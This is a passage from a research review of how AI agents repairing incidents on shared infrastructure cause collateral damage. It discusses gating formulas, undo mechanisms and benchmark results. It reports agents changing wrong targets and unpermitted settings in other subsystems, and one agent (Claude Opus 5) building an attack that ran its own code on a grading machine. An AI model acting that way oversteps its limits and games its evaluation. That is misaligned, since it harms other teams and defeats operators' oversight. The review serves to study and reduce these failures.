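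The trusted program in that design also uses dependencies inferred from traces to limit which services a plan may touch. But when the researcher raised or lowered the thresholds for these limits by half, the harm rates stayed the same. The researcher's explanation is that safety depends on the restricted set of actions and not on the thresholds. Both experiments used GPT-4-generation models, so the damage rates for unrestricted agents may not apply to current agents.

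### How a missing edge gets past the gate

GuardedAct's gate depends on an action's blast radius as a share of the largest blast radius among the candidates. With a threshold of 0.6, an action passes if

$$\frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}} \le \frac{0.4}{1 - r}$$

where $r$ is the reversibility score for that type of action. Cai and colleagues set these scores from 30 recoveries that they had labelled by hand.

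| Action | Reversibility score | Largest share at which the agent may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | any |
| Rate limit | 0.45 | 73% |
| Traffic shift | 0.30 | 57% |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% |

Suppose an agent considers restarting the shop's database or moving all of the shop's traffic to another data centre. The traffic shift has the larger blast radius, 2.0. The restart's true blast radius is 1.2, of which reporting contributes 0.4. The ratio is 0.6, so the restart's rollback confidence is

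$$1 - 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.46$$

and the agent hands over. If the graph lacks the edge from reporting to the database, the restart's blast radius appears to be 0.8 and the ratio falls to 0.4. The score becomes

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.64$$

and the agent restarts the database without asking. One missing edge is enough to turn a handover into an outage for the reporting team.

The simulator doesn't catch this error because it traces effects through the same graph as the gate. That graph has no link to carry the failure to reporting, so the simulator shows reporting as healthy. The simulator is therefore not an independent check, since it misses the same dependencies as the gate.

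A missing edge elsewhere in the graph can have the opposite effect. If the record omits some services that the traffic shift would disturb, $B_{\max}$ shrinks and the restart looks worse than it is. The agent then hands over a restart it could have carried out.

Scaling up every estimate by the same factor does not help the gate allow for gaps in the dependency graph. If the graph shows about 70% of dependents, dividing every blast radius by 0.7 increases both parts of the ratio equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. The gate can account for incomplete records only if the operator knows where the gaps are or adds an absolute limit on blast radius.

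The ratio causes other problems even when the graph is complete. If a restart is the only candidate and disturbs anything, its ratio is 1 and its score is 0.10, so the agent always hands it over, even if the effect is small. Adding a much more disruptive candidate to the list can make the same restart pass, although it is no safer. Because the language model writes the list, it can inadvertently change whether the agent is allowed to act on its own.

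A configuration rollback always passes because its score can't fall below 0.90, even if it restores an older order format that breaks the night's reports.

The billing job would probably not affect the gate even if its edge were in the graph. The formula weights each service by the number of requests it receives, and a job that starts on a timer may receive none. The simulation also covers only one minute, so it would miss the effect of an afternoon restart on a job that runs at midnight. The learned blast-radius estimate in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* has a similar limit, because its training labels record only whether a service deviated within 60 seconds of an action.

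Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes a complete graph, which may not be available where services change quickly. They did not test the system with edges removed, so the 5.2% figure applies to complete graphs. Repeating the 500 trials with a random tenth of the edges deleted would show how much of the benefit is lost.

### Giving a model the dependencies

Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, varied only the information given to a model. The task was to fix security weaknesses rather than outages, but it involves the same danger. For example, if a scanner reports that a service has unrestricted network access, the standard patch blocks all of the service's outgoing traffic. This clears the warning but cuts the service off from everything it depends on.

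Four language models wrote patches for 31 weaknesses in a 36-deployment test cluster modelled on a healthcare provider. In one condition, they saw the scanner's report and the current configuration. In the other, they also saw which services called the affected service, which services it called, the ports it used, and the names of the passwords and settings it was allowed to read.

| Weaknesses | Correct patches without the extra facts | Correct patches with them |
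|---|---|---|
| 25 that need facts about the running system | 11.1% | 78.0% |
| 6 that the report alone is enough to fix | 95.8% | 95.8% |

The second row serves as a control. If the longer prompt alone explained the gains, the patches for those six weaknesses should have improved too, although they had little room to do so. The effect was strongest for network rules and for passwords built into the software. No model produced a correct patch for either without the extra facts, and 95% of patches were correct with them.

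This is better evidence for the value of dependency information than the GuardedAct trials, because the models and weaknesses were the same in both conditions. The size of the gap is less informative, because Shaikh chose the 25 weaknesses so that the standard fix would break something or lack a necessary value, and did not estimate how common such cases are in real systems. The patches were also scored by a program that checked their text for the expected values and could mark a working patch wrong if it allowed more access than necessary, and nobody counted how many services failed after each patch.

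Extra information could also mislead the models. With it, correct patches for one class of weakness fell from eight of eight to five. The patch only had to add a note to a claims service's configuration, but three of the four models, given an identifier for the running software, changed which software the service used, which cut its links to two other services.

Shaikh warns that the destructive patch returns if a dependency is missing from the map. By default, the system collects calls over a five-minute window, so a network rule written in the afternoon for the shop's billing job could omit the calls the job makes at night and block that night's run.

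### Better diagnosis is a different benefit

Dependency graphs also help agents find faults. *GALA* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GALA+, which uses a graph to keep its investigation focused. It ranks suspect services by their measurements and traces. Agents then examine the top six in parallel, each reading its service's measurements, error logs and immediate neighbours in the graph. An agent that is at least 60% confident stops. Otherwise, it examines the callers and called services, two at a time, until it finds a convincing suspect or runs out of neighbours.

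The researchers tested GALA+ on 90 faults in a shop system with 17 services and 90 in a ticket-booking system with 69. It ranked the right component first in 74% and 73% of cases. The best earlier method based on language models reached 48% in both systems, and the best methods without language models reached 67%. A diagnosis took about a minute. Removing the part that scores services by their traces and position in the graph cut accuracy from 74% to 36% in the shop, but only from 73% to 69% in the booking system.

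These results don't show that the graph reduces collateral damage. GALA+ also recommends repairs, but nobody carried them out, and two language models and three engineers graded only the written recommendations. The engineers gave them 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 for feasibility, which measures whether the steps are concrete and possible in that system. None of the grading criteria covers what else a step might break.

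A correct diagnosis can prevent damage from repairs to the wrong component, but repairing the right one can still damage its dependents. In a hypothetical extreme case, the shop's database causes 100 incidents. The agent restarts the database if its diagnosis is correct, which interrupts reporting, and otherwise restarts the front end, which no other component depends on. Raising diagnostic accuracy from 48% to 74% would then repair 26 more incidents but also interrupt reporting 26 more times.

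When GALA+ ranks the possible causes of a fault, it raises a service's score if many other services call it and it calls few itself, because such services are more likely to be the true cause. These services also have the most dependents. An agent that gets better at finding their faults will therefore propose more restarts of shared components, so it has more need to look up who relies on them.

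*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) separates the choice of target from permission to act. In one test, the front end of a demonstration social network responded slowly, but traces showed that another service was causing the delay. Using the traces, both a fixed program and a language model chose the right service every time, while Kubernetes' usual automatic scaling, which reacts to processor load, never chose it.

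Rules outside the model then determine whether the repair may run. They cover, for example, which actions are allowed, which need a person's approval, and how many copies of a service may be offline at once. None of the rules in ARBITER's published list checks what depends on the target. The design therefore uses dependency data to choose a repair but relies on general limits to protect everything else. Google partly relies on such limits too, through the gateway that checks its agents' actions.

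### A network on which no agent did damage

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) varied the interface through which an agent changes a network, while keeping the model, its instructions and its maximum number of steps the same. With a raw shell, the agent can type any command on each device. With a typed transactional interface, the agent states which service it wants, and other software works out the commands, checks the result and reverses the steps if something fails.

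The test network had about 25 emulated devices and already carried many other services, which a careless change could disrupt. The agent had to add two sites to one customer's 25-site network, move two others and remove one. The researchers prepared six versions of this task from different random seeds and tested each version with both interfaces.

| | Raw shell | Typed transactional interface |
|---|---|---|
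| Successful runs | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Steps | 40 (the limit) | 3 |
| Text processed by the model | about 375,000 tokens | about 42,000 tokens |
| Runs that damaged another customer's service | 0 | 0 |

With the shell, the agent set up about 85% of the required connections each time but never finished. On a simpler task with lost packets and cut-off devices, it failed all four attempts with the shell and succeeded in all four with the typed interface. The typed interface had an advantage there because the agent didn't have to inspect a broken network before choosing each command. The interface also combined structured requests, automatic reversal and much prior engineering, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

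None of the 88 reported runs, across all tasks and interfaces, damaged another customer's service (bottom row of the table). Even the raw shell, which had no safeguards of its own, caused no such damage, so adding a list of forbidden commands could not reduce it.

Bracciale and colleagues give two reasons. The agents tended to abandon a task when they got stuck instead of trying something drastic. The network also kept each customer's routes in a separate table, so a mistake in one customer's table couldn't affect another customer, even when both used the same addresses on the same router.

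This is the best experimental support for designing a system so that an agent's ignorance does little harm, since the agents did not need to know who else used the routers. But 88 runs are too few to show that the design is safe. If the true rate of damage were 3%, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing none in 88 runs, and the paper's target rate is closer to one in 100,000.

### Letting the agent try again

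Isolation limits how far damage can spread, while an undo mechanism limits how long it lasts. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system around undo. Before each attempt, the system records the current state. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system calculates the severity of the resulting state:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 |A| + w_2 |V| + w_3 |L|$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service commitments and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, each with a weight. If severity is no higher than before, the system keeps the changes. If it is higher, an undo agent undoes the commands in reverse order and the repair agent tries something else.

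The researchers tested the system with and without its undo mechanism on problems from two existing benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, using GPT-4o.

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% solved | 11.1% solved |
| Several attempts without undo | 23.1% solved | 50% solved |
| Several attempts with undo | 69.2% solved | 50% solved |

On AIOpsLab, an agent that retried from the state its last attempt had left solved only one more problem than an agent with a single attempt. With undo, it solved seven more, apparently because failed repairs no longer left the system harder to fix.

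Undo made no difference on ITBench because the agent learned to restart failing programs one by one. In eight of the 18 problems, a restart removed the fault because the software that caused it did not recognise the new copy of the program. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on real faults such as a wrong setting. Success on the benchmark also depends mainly on whether alerts have stopped, so a restart can count as a success without any check for less visible damage.

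Neither benchmark result measures collateral damage, and the rule for keeping changes allows some. Suppose checkout's failure raises three alerts, each with a weight of 1. A repair clears all three but stops the reporting service, which raises one new alert with the same weight. Severity has fallen from 3 to 1, so the system keeps the repair. Before the agent finishes, it also checks whether user requests succeed and components are running, which might reveal the reporting failure. But if the repair would also make the midnight billing run fail, neither the alerts nor these checks would reveal that in advance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that side effects that raise no immediate alert may go undetected.

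Undo also cannot prevent harm during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a repair with a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the system restores the earlier state. The proof that severity never ends up above its starting value covers only the states between attempts, but customers also use the system during attempts. On AIOpsLab, the agent retried at least once in more than 80% of problems and at least five times in more than 30%. On shared infrastructure, each of those attempts could interrupt other teams. *POLAR* (2026) similarly criticizes this kind of rollback because reviewers can audit it only after the agent has acted.

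### Components that have to be shared

Isolation worked in the network experiment because each customer's services could run without the others'. Many other components are shared because services need to use the same thing. For example, reporting needs the orders that checkout writes, so giving each service its own database would cut reporting off from those orders. A second copy of the database helps during a restart, but if an agent deletes orders, the deletion will normally reach both copies.

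Bracciale and colleagues say their experiment did not cover this case. Their example is a firewall with one set of rules for all customers. An agent that clears the rules to fix one customer's connection could cut off everyone else, and separate routing tables would not prevent this. The password vault and DNS servers described earlier present the same problem.

An operator can use this distinction to decide where dependency records deserve the most effort. An incomplete list of dependents is a small risk for a component that serves one customer behind a tested boundary. The shop's database, a shared firewall or a password vault needs a much better list. The boundary also needs testing, since Redshift's logins turned out to depend on one region even for customers on other continents.

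Agents that use typed actions still need these records. "Restart, database" is a valid action with a clear target, but the agent still has to find out who uses the database. A typed interface can make some mistakes impossible to express, such as a command that accidentally selects every server, but a permitted action can still harm dependents that the interface's designers didn't know about.

### Actions that nobody can undo

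Chen and colleagues assume that undo restores the earlier state exactly. They try to enforce this by blocking actions that have no inverse, such as deleting a whole section of a cluster, and by replacing others with safer versions. If the agent tries to delete a file, for example, the system moves it to backup storage instead. *Rebooting Microreboot* likewise blocks irreversible actions, including payments and messages to users, unless a person authorises them.

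Configuration is relatively easy to undo. Kubernetes keeps a description of how the system should look and works to match it, so an undo agent can restore an earlier description. This does not bring back requests that customers lost in the meantime or reverse effects outside the cluster. If the shop's billing job runs twice after a restart and charges customers twice, the shop still has to issue refunds after the old configuration is restored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that very few systems can reverse effects such as payments and deletions.

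Other people's changes make undo harder. STRATUS allows only one of its agents to change the system at a time, but engineers, automatic scaling and other teams' agents also change shared infrastructure. Suppose an agent changes a database setting at 2:00, and another team adjusts the same setting at 2:05 to handle a surge in traffic. If the agent undoes its change at 2:10 by restoring the original value, it also removes the other team's fix. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may therefore require coordinating with other agents. To coordinate, the agent has to know who else uses the component, so it still needs the dependency information that undo was meant to replace.

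An agent also needs to know in advance whether it can undo an action. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels do not directly specify which action would undo the tool's effect, who is authorized to take it, what it costs or how long it remains possible. Before the PocketOS incident, for example, a "destructive" label would have been correct for both ways of deleting a Railway volume, but customers could recover only the volumes they had deleted through the dashboard.

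Forbidding every action that can't be reliably undone would stop an agent from resolving some incidents, such as a full disk when the only remedy is to delete data. Isolation and undo offer little protection in that case. The agent has to find out who uses the data before deleting any of it, and hand the incident over if the records don't show this.

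## How current agents act when the scope of a repair is unclear

An agent can hand over an unclear case only if it notices that the case is unclear. Several benchmarks from 2026 test parts of this skill. In one, the instruction doesn't say exactly what to change. In the others, the agent sees only the symptoms of a fault and has to work out how far the repair should reach.

### Vague instructions

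*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench, which has 69 kinds of routine operations task, such as rolling back a release, silencing an alert or deleting old files. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. The researchers wrote one clear instruction for each task and derived 31 variants from it, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

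The variants differ in how plainly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and whether they place the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one. In the shop, the clearest version might be "restart checkout in the test cluster", and a vague one "restart the stuck one". All 32 versions have the same system, tools and correct action, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

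Ji and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without approval. Afterwards, a program compared the system with its earlier state. A run counted as crossing a boundary if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by using too broad a command.

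| Harness and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Asked a question | Refused | Only analysed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
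| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The last column is what the paper calls deferment. In the remaining runs, the agent apparently stopped without an informative message.

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure, with agents crossing a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, because it counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. Operators need both figures because the first doesn't account for how often an agent acts. DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code each crossed a boundary in about 56% of the runs in which they acted, but DeepSeek acted in 83% of its runs and Haiku in only 48%. DeepSeek therefore crossed a boundary in a far larger share of its runs, though it also completed more tasks safely.

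The next table shows how behaviour changed from the clearest wording to the vaguest, or from a contained system to a shared one. The figures pool all five configurations and are weighted towards DeepSeek-v4 because it contributed the most runs.

| What varied | Runs with an action | Safe success, if the agent acted | Wrong target, if the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
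| Certainty of target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

Uncertainty about the target did the most harm. When several objects fitted the description, agents usually picked a plausible one and went ahead. The earlier example of weighing a mistake against a question shows why this is a poor choice. If asking always reveals the right target, an agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong target, multiplied by the harm of that mistake, exceeds the harm of asking. At a 9.6% chance of error, asking is worthwhile if the mistake is more than about ten times as bad as asking. At 75.1%, it is worthwhile if the mistake is more than about a third worse. Agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs where the target was least certain.

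The blast-radius result seems the most worrying for shared infrastructure, but it is also the hardest to interpret. If someone clearly asks for a particular change to a production system, the agent should usually make it, so some of the flat response to blast radius is reasonable. The published rates pool clear and vague instructions, so they don't show what agents did when the target was uncertain and the stakes were high, which is when caution matters most.

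The warning also appeared only in the wording, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same components and connections in both versions. The result therefore shows that agents barely react to a description of a large blast radius. UnderSpecBench does not test whether they would react differently to a dependency graph that listed forty dependents.

Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but a larger blast radius had little effect. With Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs that ended in a question rose from 42.0% to 47.1%. Refusals across all configurations rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Ji and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, which is what object the user means, whereas a warning about danger does not point to a missing fact. On shared infrastructure, though, the agent could ask who else uses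 the component.

The harness also affects what an agent does. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool. When the model did act, though, it crossed a boundary more often in Codex (68% of the time) than in OpenCode (56%).

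Agents did worst on the tasks closest to incident repair. They exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% of runs involving deployments and traffic, and in 77.2% of those involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The rate for the other seven kinds of task ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the shared mechanisms these tasks involve, such as routing rules and quotas, where an edit meant for one service can affect many. The 77.2% figure comes from only a few tasks, seven according to the paper's task list but three according to its discussion of limitations.

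The rates may not hold for the strongest agents, because two of the three models are small. The paper also describes its results as a stress test of agents working without approval. A company that requires approval for each command would catch some of these errors, provided the reviewer notices the wrong target.

### Changes outside the faulty subsystem

The instructions in UnderSpecBench at least specify what kind of change to make, but during an incident an agent often has to choose the change itself. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) tests this with 20 repair tasks in three applications: a workplace chat system, an online shop and a business management program. Ten models attempted every task repeatedly, for 3,000 runs in total. Each agent had up to an hour, narrow permissions, and read-only access to measurements and logs.

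A run counts as a success only if it passes two gates. The outcome gate keeps traffic flowing for three minutes after the agent stops and measures successful requests, response times and errors. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed only permitted settings and left protected data intact.

Agents passed both gates in 1,139 runs, or 38%. In another 990 runs, they restored the service but failed the safety gate. Checking only for recovery would have given a success rate of 71%. Some of those 990 runs caused no collateral damage, since a repair that disappears after a restart also fails the safety gate.

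Fu and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. They count 1,948 failures, although their gate results add up to only 1,861. In 448 of them, or 23%, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit. For 439 of these, a record shows which setting it was:

| What the agent changed | Failures |
|---|---|
| A setting in a different subsystem from the fault | 261 |
| A neighbouring setting in the right subsystem | 70 |
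| The right setting, but beyond its allowed limit | 57 |
| A protected setting of the database server | 51 |

These figures are direct evidence that agents change subsystems that aren't at fault, but they don't measure harm. The agents could not see the checks, so some may have broken a rule they had no way of knowing. A change to another subsystem might also have affected no one. On a live system, however, each such change risks breaking a healthy component and at best works around the fault.

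The models differed widely. The last column below is calculated from the published failure shares. It excludes runs in which the agent never declared the repair finished, because those are a separate failure category in the paper.

| Model | Passed both gates | Failed through a change that was not permitted, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 11% |
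| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 21% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 23% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 16% |

Agents that are good at repairs do not always avoid forbidden changes. Claude Opus 5.5 passed almost as often as GPT-6 Astra but made forbidden changes about three times as often. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about as often as Claude Opus 5 but made a third as many forbidden changes. Most models ran in their own company's harness, which may explain some of the difference.

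An agent also needs restraint after finding the right repair. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, yet 672 of them failed. About half of the 672 failed a safety check, in many cases because the agent had undone its own success. In 145 runs, it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

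Among runs with a complete repair, 69.6% passed when the agent made no further changes, compared with 53.0% when it did. Selection probably explains some of the gap, because an agent has more reason to keep changing things if the system still looks unhealthy. The maintenance and connection-limit cases are better evidence that further changes can cause failures, because the extra change caused the failure in those cases.

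The other half of the 672 failed because the service had not recovered when grading began. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was under way, and the agent could have waited and checked again. More often the fault had left duplicate records or a backlog that waiting alone would not clear. An agent must therefore keep monitoring the system after it stops making changes.

More reasoning helped little with any of this. Eight of the models ran at five levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the cost per run more than doubled, while the pass rate rose only from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

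During development, an early version of the tasks left out instructions needed to submit a repair, and Claude Opus 5 built an attack that ran its own code on the grading machine. Fu and colleagues blame the poorly built environment for allowing this. An agent that can't finish a task by permitted means may look for other means, much as the agent in the PocketOS incident used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

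### How much agents look before they act

Agents in Incident-Arena might have changed other subsystems because they didn't check how the components are connected. SRE-Marathon (Tian et al., September 2026) offers some evidence on this because one of its tools returns a call graph built from traces. Each run introduces about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at any time. The agent wakes every two minutes, reads the alerts and may act. Between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could belong to more than one active fault, so the agent often can't tell which services a given incident involves.

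Risk is the share of an agent's actions that fall outside the services the incident's fault could affect. Average risk ranged from 0 to 0.349. No agent attempted an operation that the rules forbade outright. The designs below are those whose use of the call graph is clearest.

| Agent design | Who decides to read the call graph | Risk with Kimi K2.5 | Risk with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls | The model | 0.217 | 0.349 |
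| Codex | The model | 0.171 | 0.104 |
| Claude Code | The model | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| RAG, which retrieves data and then writes one plan | The program, every time | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Keep-agent, which adds fixed rules for grouping alerts | The program, every time | 0.014 | 0.000 |

RAG and Keep-agent, the two designs that read the call graph every time, strayed in at most 1.5% of actions, while ReAct strayed in more than a fifth. The compulsory lookup may account for this difference, but RAG and Keep-agent also restrict the model to a single plan per wake-up and choose most of its evidence for it, and either restriction could explain the low risk. Claude Code had no compulsory lookup and also scored zero. The paper groups tool calls only into reading, changing and reporting, so it doesn't show how often Claude Code or ReAct read the graph before a repair.

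The scores are also unstable. With Kimi K2.5 on one application, ReAct's risk was 0.136, 0.250 or 0.593, depending on the random schedule of faults. That spread is larger than most differences between agents. Some agents acted so rarely that a single action changed their scores a lot. OpsMem, a method built mainly for diagnosis, took only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5.

The risk score is a weak guide to collateral damage. An agent can make needless repairs and still score low. With Kimi K2.5, nearly half of the actions by RAG and Keep-agent did not touch any service with an active fault of its own. Many of them still counted as "in scope" because the scope includes every service that the fault might affect. ReAct's score has the opposite problem. At least 44 of its 46 actions with the same model hit a service that was faulty, so part of its high score probably comes from repairs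 that it filed under the wrong incident.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much users suffered compared with a run in which no agent acted. With Kimi K2.5, RAG led to 150.5% of the damage seen without an agent, even though its risk was only 0.015. This measure is noisy too. ORBIT, an agent that never changed anything, should have scored 100% but scored 92.8% with Kimi K2.5 and 98.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna. OpsMem reached 124.3% with its five actions. The RAG result is still a warning that actions within the permitted scope can hurt users.

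In SREGym, Clark and colleagues found that agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first repair. Two commands made up around 87% of all read operations, one showing the current state of components and the other their logs. Stratus, the undo-based system described earlier, has special tools for metrics, traces and dependency graphs, which accounted for 15% to 17% of its calls with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 used only 2% to 3% of their calls to get metrics, traces and similar data.

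A component's state and logs mostly show what it depends on and contain little about what depends on it. The agents in SREGym seem to have examined the broken component closely but its dependents rarely, if at all.

The agents also often stopped gathering evidence too early. When Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances, all the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. Sometimes they had already seen evidence of the real cause and set it aside. After a wrong diagnosis, agents still ended the failure in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and on whether there were disturbances.

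Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis also take more attempts, which adds to the risk on shared infrastructure. Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. SREGym checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy, but Fu and colleagues note that it does not grade collateral damage or the scope of a repair.

Reading the call graph would not be enough if the agent misjudged how harm spreads. Lu and colleagues analysed 5,000 diagnostic runs, most with Qwen3.5-Plus and the rest with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents were better at naming the services a fault had reached than at reconstructing how it had spread from one to the next, even when they had found the right source. Predicting the effects of its own restart is a similar task for an agent, but harder because the harm has not happened yet.

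### The right diagnosis and the wrong repair

Better diagnosis would prevent some repairs to healthy components, but the agent would still have to choose a repair that fits the fault. In July 2026, Qi, Luan and colleagues tested this choice in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, using 302 faults in a demonstration shop. The model received logs, events, measurements and the state of the system. It had to name the faulty service, the type of fault, and a repair and its target. A repair counted as valid if it matched one the researchers had listed for that incident.

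The best results came from models with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. The paper names the model families but not the versions.

| Model family, with retrieval | Named the right service | Invalid repair after a fully correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 99.7% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Kimi | 99.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen | 99.0% | 50.0% |
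| MiniMax | 98.3% | 62.0% |

The five models did well when the usual remedy was a restart or more capacity. None ever proposed a valid repair for DNS faults, although they named the right service at least 88% of the time. A typical mistake was restarting the service that couldn't find another one instead of repairing the name lookup between them. In a live test, Qwen's plans for DNS faults often left out which dependency needed repair.

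Before restarting a service, an agent needs a list of the services that depend on it, but the list would not prevent that mistake. To repair a DNS fault, the agent has to know what the faulty service itself depends on. An agent that knows neither can break a working service without fixing the faulty one. If a DNS fault keeps reporting from finding the shop's database and the agent restarts the database, checkout stops working and reporting stays broken.

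An invalid repair is not always harmful. Of the invalid proposals by these five models, 67.9% used the wrong kind of operation, and 29.7% had a plausible operation but an incomplete or badly formed plan. A system that rejects badly formed plans would never carry out the second kind. Only 1.3% had the wrong target, so these models mostly chose the wrong remedy for the right component, which is a different weakness from the guessing in UnderSpecBench.

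The scoring may be too strict as well. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen's plans on a live system but counted a recovery only if the plan was already on the list of valid repairs. All 146 listed plans worked. The published results don't show whether any unlisted plan would have worked. The researchers also created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that simulates failures. Clark and colleagues criticise tests that rely on such tools, because the only true remedy may be to switch the tool off.

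A comparison with a fixed rule suggests that the models added little judgement of their own. The researchers' rule assigns one repair to each type of fault, such as a restart for a crashed service. Given the correct diagnosis every time, it chose a valid repair in 59.9% of incidents. GLM, the best model, did so in 60.5% of the incidents it diagnosed correctly. More evidence did not reliably improve the models' repairs. When the researchers added events and measurements to the logs, the share of valid repairs rose from 32.1% to 48.0% for Qwen, fell from 54.6% to 51.0% for Kimi and stayed at 61.9% for GLM.

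SRE-Marathon includes a live example of the same weakness. Claude Code correctly identified a service that had stopped working after a faulty release. It then made two useless configuration changes and tried a third change, which the safety layer blocked, before choosing a rollback. By then, the fault was about to end on its own. The wrong attempts wasted time and added needless changes to a running system.

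These benchmarks rarely include human results for comparison. An exception is DBA-Bench (2026), a set of 106 problems on live PostgreSQL databases. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely resolved 93.4% of the problems, whereas the best automated system, whose underlying model they do not name, managed 17.9%. Since skilled people could resolve most of the problems safely, impossible tasks or unreasonable rules do not fully explain the low automated score. However, DBA-Bench covers only databases, where administrators have long experience with how repairs can go wrong.

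### Tests in which waiting never wins

Incident-Arena gives no credit to an agent that does nothing. Fu and colleagues checked this for all 20 tasks, because a task is flawed if the problem goes away without a repair. The benchmark therefore has no case in which the right decision is to leave the system alone. Their comparison of earlier benchmarks shows the same gap in nearly every test that lets an agent change a live system. AIOpsLab has two problems without a fault, but it grades only whether the agent detects that nothing is wrong. ORCA-bench has 195 cases without a fault, but its agents work with recorded data and can't change anything.

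InfraBench (2026) is a set of 12 tasks in which agents set up, move or restore infrastructure. Its checks for lasting repairs, which test the result under load and after a restart, come close to Incident-Arena's. It also uses a language model to flag risky commands. According to the same comparison, it has no cases in which doing nothing is correct either.

Such cases are common in practice. Nearly half of the severe incidents on the language-model platform described at the start ended without a technical change. An agent could score well on any of these repair benchmarks and still respond to each of those incidents with an unnecessary restart.

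The other benchmarks also favour action. In UnderSpecBench, a sensible question does not count as a safe success, although Ji and colleagues report questions separately and want future versions to reward them. In SRE-Marathon, faults disappear after four to twelve minutes, and an agent gets credit for a repair only if it acts before then. An operator who picks an agent by its headline score may therefore pick one that acts too readily.

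The bias could also make agents look less restrained than they are. A model that recognises a test may infer that there is something to repair. Fu and colleagues removed obvious signs of a test from their instructions because they were concerned about such effects. An agent on call might wait more often than one in a test, but checking this would require cases with no fault, or with a fault that clears by itself.

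None of these runs varies access to dependency records while holding everything else fixed. Ji and colleagues varied the instruction, Fu and colleagues varied the model and its reasoning effort, and Qi and colleagues varied the logs, events and measurements given to the model. In SRE-Marathon, all the agents had access to the same call graph. Shaikh's experiment with security patches did isolate the effect of dependency information, but it did not involve live repairs.

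It is therefore unknown how many of the 261 changes to the wrong subsystem in Incident-Arena a dependency graph would have prevented. Some of the agents that made these changes may have lacked information about dependencies, while others may have had enough and acted anyway. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by removing the call graph from some SRE-Marathon runs and comparing them with runs that keep it. They would have to repeat the comparison over many fault schedules, since a single schedule can change an agent's risk score by more than the graph is likely to.

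## Training agents to look, wait, ask or hand over

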